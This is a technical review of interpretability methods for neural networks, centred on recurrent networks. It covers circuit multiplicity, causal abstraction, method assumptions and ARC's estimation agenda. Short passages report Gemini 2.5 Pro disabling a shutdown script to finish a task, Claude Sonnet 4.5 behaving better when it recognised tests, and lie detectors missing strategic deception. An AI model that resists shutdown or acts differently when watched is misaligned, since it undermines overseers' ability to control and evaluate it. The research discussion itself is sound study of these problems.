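Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. Larger networks often do less of it, which tends to make their dynamics more varied, so Huang and colleagues held it roughly constant when they compared networks of different sizes.

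The results for weights need some caution because the distance measure allows only for reordering of units. The units of a tanh network can also change sign without changing what the network computes, so two networks that differ only in signs would seem far apart. Weight penalties often shrink all the weights, which also shrinks the distance and may account for some of the agreement between penalised networks.

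The choice of measure matters for activity too. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' representations without considering how each state leads to the next, the same four factors no longer had consistent effects. In a later summary of the work, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, penalties or harder tasks for finding mechanisms that networks share, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning for studying individual differences.

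On harder tasks, the connections varied more between networks even as the dynamics became more similar. A circuit found in one network may therefore not be the one other networks use for the same task. A description in terms of attractors is more likely to apply to other networks than a list of connections.

A network's dynamics don't determine its connections. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) constructs two networks with the same hidden activity and outputs but different connectivity. Adding noise to the input did not reveal the difference. The networks responded differently to the same input only once they began to learn a new task.

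Some kinds of separation recur across training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that developed several different internal structures for the same task. In most runs, though, the population responsible for the theta rhythm remained relatively independent. This makes it a better candidate for a real module than a group that appears in only one run.

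Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the task requires the shared mechanism, because ordinary training may favour it over other solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests this by penalising each new network if its activity can be linearly predicted from that of earlier ones. The paper reports that the new networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without the usual fixed points and slow regions. They tended to hold information in subspaces that changed over time, and some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

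### Many circuits in one network

A single trained network may have more than one circuit that fits its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. These networks were feed-forward, not recurrent. The main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

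Researchers took a network with six hidden units and ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 gave the correct answer for every input. The researchers then tried to interpret each unit in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

One unit can support several interpretations. For example, its activity might be the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that it is always 0, 1 or 2. The unit then computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2. Both interpretations may remain possible if other units supply the information that each interpretation leaves out.

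Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for units whose activity matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers intervened to change those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

The number of possible explanations grew with the size of the network. When each hidden layer was enlarged from two to five units, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one match, and none had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers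 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

An unrolled RNN has far more possible circuits than a feed-forward network with the same number of units. Because its weights repeat at every step, we could require each unit to keep the same role throughout, which may rule out some interpretations. But units in an RNN can change roles, as those in the three-unit ring did, so this requirement could also rule out the correct interpretation.

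Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a network. Having several is a bigger problem for a claim about modules. If two different circuits can each do the task alone, neither is necessary, so finding one that works doesn't show that the network depends on it. We can't always choose between circuits by size, because several may be equally small. A better test is to remove the proposed circuit and see whether the rest of the network can still do the task.

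### Matching a network to any algorithm

The search from algorithm to network belongs to an approach called causal abstraction. Suppose we think a network that adds three numbers first computes s, the sum of the first two. For the input 1, 2, 3, s is 3. If we replace it with 9, the value of s for an input that begins 4, 5, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. We then make the same replacement in the network by swapping in the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents s for the second input. The network passes this test if it also outputs 12, and the percentage of such tests it passes is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

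An alignment map specifies which part of the hidden state represents s. Most researchers use a linear map, so s corresponds to a direction or subspace. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

Roughly, if every input leads to a different hidden state, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table, translating each state into whatever value of s the algorithm requires. It can also translate a swapped value back into a state that makes the rest of the network produce 12. We then learn something about the map from the match, but almost nothing about how the network adds.

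In practice, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy with nonlinear maps on a task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Small trained models that could not do this task also matched an algorithm for it. However, Sutter and colleagues found that a simpler map was enough as training progressed, so the map's complexity is still somewhat informative.

They leave algorithms with feedback loops to future work, but an RNN can be unrolled into a feed-forward network, so a similar problem may arise for RNNs. The parity network described earlier suggests a limit to this problem, because hidden states from different strings merged during its training. If two strings lead to exactly the same state, no map can recover a variable that differs between them. So, to the extent that the states really became identical, the automaton found in that network is harder to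 dismiss as a product of a flexible map.

Restricting maps to linear functions would miss the magnitude code in the small GRUs, so it is not a complete solution. The formula used for the magnitude edits was nonlinear but tightly constrained, so it is much less able to act as a lookup table than an arbitrary function is.

### Controls for recurrent networks

An untrained network shows how high a method can score when there is no learned mechanism to find. Researchers should repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, using the same kind of map and the same amount of fitting. In a lesion study, they also have to train the random network's output layer, because otherwise there is no performance to lose. Saha and colleagues used random matrices and shuffled answers, which test the search itself, but they left their trained networks unchanged.

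Held-out interventions are another control. We fit a map for s on one set of swaps, then test it on a different kind, such as swaps with larger numbers, longer sequences or two variables changed at once. In an RNN that adds a long list, a map fitted at the second step should also work at the fifth if the network keeps its running sum in the same form, but we shouldn't expect a lookup table for the second step to work there. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network might store the sum differently at later steps.

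Limits on the map's complexity help most if researchers choose them before seeing the result. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, so one practical response is to report the accuracy for a range of limits, in both the trained network and an untrained one. If a simple map works only in the trained network, this is good evidence that training created the structure. If the accuracy is similar in both networks at every limit, the method has probably found nothing specific to the trained network.

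These controls can reveal that an explanation is false, but they don't show whether a true one is complete. We would need something like ARC's mechanistic estimates to test completeness, because those also have to account for the network's errors.

Testing the methods on a dense recurrent network with a known answer would also help, since the processor and the fly's compass are both sparsely connected. The multi-task networks that Marschall and colleagues built by hand would be suitable, because the researchers chose each task's subspace. A good search should recover those subspaces from the activity and weights, and a good lesion study should show how the tasks suppress each other.

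## What interpretability methods lose where modules fail

Most interpretability methods need a network to have parts. Controls can show whether a method has found real structure, but they can't create parts that the network lacks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, work out what each part does, and test the result. A mistake in the first step carries over to the others. The paper reports that neurons, attention heads and layers have all proved unreliable as parts, and that the field still has no solid theory of what the right parts would be.

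### What each method assumes

| Method | Separability it assumes | What goes wrong without it | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | Everything outside the circuit can stay constant | Many small effects fall below the cut-off but matter together | Finding the components with the largest effects |
| Sparse autoencoders | Each state is a sum of a few fixed directions | The dictionary misses activity that the network uses | Suggesting features nobody thought to look for |
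| Parameter decomposition | Each input needs only a few simple pieces of the weights | Inputs need most of the pieces, or the pieces change each other's effects | Finding a simple mechanism spread over many units |
| Probes | One property is readable whatever else the state contains | Other properties distort the reading | Detecting the property in familiar conditions |
| Steering | Activity can move along one direction without disturbing much else | Other behaviours change too, or later steps undo the edit | Changing a behaviour when the side effects are measurable |

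Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple pieces, looking for a split in which any one input needs only a few of them. The pieces don't have to correspond to separate units. In the three-unit memory described earlier, the method should find the single piece m nᵀ, even though deleting any of the units changed the memory. But even the correct pieces may not work independently. In the networks of Marschall and colleagues, each task has its own simple piece, yet a stronger task can shut down a weaker one, so someone who recovered every piece perfectly but studied them one at a time would still predict the wrong behaviour.

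The rows for circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders matter most because most attempts to list a network's parts use one or both methods.

In circuit discovery, a researcher ranks components by their effect on the output, keeps those at the top and holds the rest at their average values. Suppose a unit in the circuit carries a signal with a standard deviation of 1. It also receives input from 400 units outside the circuit, each of which adds or subtracts 0.05. Switching any one of these from low to high moves the unit by 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.2 discards all 400. If they vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √400 = 1, which is as large as the signal's. The circuit then leaves out half the unit's variance.

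Testing the circuit by itself can hide this problem, because holding the other 400 units constant removes their interference and may make the circuit work better than it does in the full network. The ranking is still useful for working out broadly what the network does. For example, ARC's account of the running maximum in its 432-parameter network describes a real computation but doesn't predict the network's accuracy.

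Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem with whatever their dictionaries leave out. Researchers measure this by replacing a model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, using reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions lowered performance by 10 per cent when the autoencoder was trained on data for one task, and by 40 per cent when it was trained on the full range of text.

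A larger and sparser dictionary reduces the error, but at the limit it would have one item for every data point and explain nothing. Adding an "error node" keeps the model's output exact, but as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the node contains everything the dictionary missed. If a network depends on many weak contributions, as in the distributed error correction described earlier, much of the mechanism may end up in that node.

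Feedback makes reconstruction errors worse. Suppose we replace an RNN's hidden state with a reconstruction at every step, and each replacement adds an error of size 0.02 to a stored value of 1. If the memory keeps 95 per cent of its value from step to step, errors that always have the same sign build up to 0.02/(1 − 0.95) = 0.4. Errors with random signs would largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.06. In language models, much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activity, so we shouldn't assume it behaves like random noise.

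A small reconstruction error would not prove that the items in an autoencoder's dictionary are the network's own parts, because the items depend heavily on the autoencoder's training data. For example, autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good item for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have one. Autoencoders also describe a network's activity rather than the weights that produce it, and they would merge items that the network encodes as different magnitudes.

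### Three uses of an explanation

How much these failures matter depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher may want to change one behaviour, detect one property, or rule out behaviour that nobody has seen.

Changing one behaviour requires the least knowledge of how a network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to know what else the direction affected, or how the model recognised a test, as long as the edited model still gave meaningful answers. Sparse autoencoders, which might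 have supplied a cleaner direction, did no better than simple steering.

In a dense RNN, an edit may have wider side effects and its timing matters more, but researchers can measure both. Hawes and Nolan predictably shifted where their agent stopped by changing fewer than 2 per cent of its units, even though they lacked a complete account of how it tracked its position.

A probe can detect a property even if the network doesn't use the direction the probe reads, as long as the direction and the property remain correlated. That correlation may fail under new conditions. In the tanh example with two stored quantities, a large q shrank a small p by 37 per cent, so a probe calibrated while q was small would underestimate p whenever q was large. Researchers can correct for q once they know about it, but they can't correct for every quantity that might have the same effect.

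Nanda and colleagues expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, because the features seemed interpretable. That expectation was mostly wrong. They also warn that a lie detector could pass a test by catching explicit statements of intent, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

Ruling out unknown behaviour is much harder than showing that a harmful mechanism exists, because it requires a claim about everything the network could do. A search that finds no such mechanism proves little unless it covered every place one could be, including the contributions too small to label individually.

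Suppose the network does something harmful whenever the total of the same 400 units exceeds 5. If the units vary independently and we treat the total as Gaussian, this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. If every pair of units instead has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 1 to 2.2, and the harmful behaviour occurs about once in 80 inputs, even though no single unit has changed. A researcher who looked at one pair would need about 40,000 observations to distinguish its correlation from zero.

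A researcher could find the difference quickly by measuring the total, but only if they already knew which total to measure. For the first two uses, the researcher chooses the behaviour or property in advance and can check the result against it. For the third, nobody knows what to check, and a list of the largest components doesn't limit what the rest can do together. Even a correlation measured on ordinary inputs might change on unusual ones.

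### Whether explanation requires parts

Philosophers of science debated a similar problem before mechanistic interpretability existed. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built on Simon's idea of near-decomposability and described two strategies scientists usually use to find mechanisms. Decomposition divides an overall activity into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part. They treated both strategies as fallible. A first division often proves wrong, and in highly integrated systems, including some neural networks, the organisation may matter more than what each part does.

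If this is the normal route to a mechanism, failed ways of dividing a network should often lead to better ones. This happened with Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, where lesioning units did not dissociate two tasks but lesioning subspaces did. The related task pairs that couldn't be separated are weaker evidence against this position than they seem, because the parts might correspond to steps the tasks share. But the position would be hard to defend if lesions to shared steps, chosen in advance and limited to the times when those steps occur, also failed to have selective effects.

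Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in 2013 that some biological systems are too strongly coupled for either strategy. They think scientists should explain the behaviour of such systems by properties of the whole, such as the shape of its dynamics or the pattern of its connections. Such a description should still predict how a network responds to disturbances when every attempt to divide the network fails. Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point analysis partly meets this standard, since the saddles between memories predicted how the network would respond to pulses of different sizes. The automaton that van Rossem and Saxe extracted from a parity network is a clearer success, because it explains the network's answers without assigning a function to any unit.

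Other philosophers reply that these explanations can be mechanistic. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables and relations correspond to components and causal relations in the real system. Otherwise it may predict the behaviour without explaining it. A mechanism in this sense can include extensive feedback, and its components can be populations of neurons or directions in activity space.

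If the reply is right, two networks with the same dynamics may respond differently when someone changes the underlying connections. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* describes two such networks, which diverged only once they began to learn a new task. This supports the demand that an explanation be linked to the connections. It doesn't show that the link has to run through separable parts, because low-rank theory connects weights to dynamics in a network where every unit takes part.

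In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer shifted the dispute to which units should be used to explain cognition. On one view, cognition consists of signals passing between specialised neurons through particular connections. On the other, which they favour, it consists of movements within, and transformations between, the activity spaces of neural populations. On this second view, single neurons realise these spaces but are not the right units for explaining cognition. The population view is compatible with decomposition, since a population or subspace can be a part.

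On the population-level view, the same change to a population's activity should have the same effect on behaviour, whichever cells carry it. When Hawes and Nolan held two components of their agent's activity fixed, they could control whether the agent stopped, as this view predicts. But units with similar activity had very different effects when silenced, and a handful of kick neurons started the jumps in the networks of Torre and colleagues. For artificial RNNs, population activity seems to be the better starting point for explaining memory and position, while explaining rapid switching may require identifying particular units.

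### Partial or complete understanding

In December 2025, interpretability researchers had a practical version of this argument. The pragmatic side thinks the field should seek partial understanding that helps with specific problems, while the ambitious side wants to understand networks completely. Barez and colleagues later listed these positions as two of six research orientations.

Nanda and colleagues say they moved away from complete reverse engineering because it still seemed far out of reach. They recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. This is partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders and improved the standard scores, but found it hard to say what a lower reconstruction error meant if it was still above zero. They now consider autoencoders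 useful for discovering unexpected things, but think a purpose-built dataset works better when researchers already know what to study.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve looking inside the network. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

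In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues for ambitious interpretability because partial fixes may stop working without warning. He compares them to changing software settings until a program runs. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better chance of knowing when it will fail. He also argues that progress is measurable, because a researcher can replace activity with the values an explanation predicts, or remove everything outside a circuit, and check whether performance survives. He concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

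Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become much smaller. A well-known 2022 circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. But the comparison gives little evidence about whether an ordinary dense network contains circuits that small. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models.

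One reader of his essay objected that fully answering even a single question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The reader added that good approximate arguments are also hard to make in practice, partly because some components compensate when others are removed. Another reader asked whether a network might have an explanation for each region of its inputs but none that covers them all. Keane's analysis of ARC's 432-parameter network needed a different linear map for each of 90 pairs of positions, which shows that this is a realistic possibility.

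The ambitious and pragmatic sides expect different results from the same experiment. Suppose one team finds a direction that controls an RNN's behaviour in training conditions, another reconstructs the mechanism that produces that behaviour, and both predict what will happen on much longer sequences. Gao's argument implies that the reconstruction should fail less often, or at least reveal in advance where it will fail. Nanda and colleagues would expect the simpler method to do about as well for the effort, especially if the team tested it on longer sequences from the start. Hawes and Nolan's agent gives the ambitious side some support, because a component that seemed irrelevant at the training speeds mattered at new ones. But they discovered this by testing the agent at new speeds, as a pragmatic researcher would recommend.

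*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise: training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activity. One part of the assistant compresses the activity into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list. The concepts are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's real parts, so the method doesn't require finding modules. However, it doesn't solve the problem of unknown behaviour, because an assistant trained on examples is unlikely to learn about something that never happened in them.

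### Estimates without readable parts

ARC agrees with the ambitious side that an explanation should be complete, but it doesn't expect people to understand it. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) describes an explanation that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to estimate how often the network does something. ARC calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

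The central conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture there is an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's weights. ARC also requires the estimator to handle many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer.

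The estimator must also never assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. We then try 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's estimator would put it at about 0.0001, counting only the 100 tested inputs as 1, until there is an explanation of why the others should be the same. This is sensible if the network might behave well only on the inputs that people are likely to test, though it looks perverse for an ordinary average.

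The benefit would be greatest for rare events. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, too low to measure by sampling, but about 3 million samples are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results. This relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

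ARC therefore still needs a kind of separability. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that the pieces must be both simple and unable to coordinate with one another, because simple pieces might otherwise "conspire". Many of ARC's methods write an estimate as a sum of terms that should be uncorrelated, given what is known so far. These terms don't have to be units, subspaces or anything with a name. In the example of the 400 units, ARC would accept a calculation that gave the correct spread of the total, even if nobody could say what any of the units did. If an independence assumption turns out to be false, ARC expects there to be a reason that the explanation can include.

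Recurrence makes this harder because an RNN reuses its weights at every step, so errors and coincidences can repeat and reinforce each other. For this reason, ARC expects even random RNNs to be much more difficult than random feed-forward networks, and thinks solving them could be major progress towards the general case. It compares its published result on wide random networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

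*Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that methods that use a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare events. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025) argued that searching for a full explanation of a network would require deciding how much effort to spend on explaining each part of its behaviour, and that nobody knew how to do this. A later reply says that ARC's newer plan no longer seems to need such a decision. But ARC wrote in 2026 that it did not yet have a nontrivial example in which it fully understood how to find structure and use it in an estimate.

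In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) separates ARC's programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

Unlike the other positions, ARC's implies that there should be a way to calculate the accuracy of its dense 432-parameter RNN from the weights at least as efficiently as by running it. This should be possible even if the network's more densely connected units never get a readable description and don't form modules at any level.
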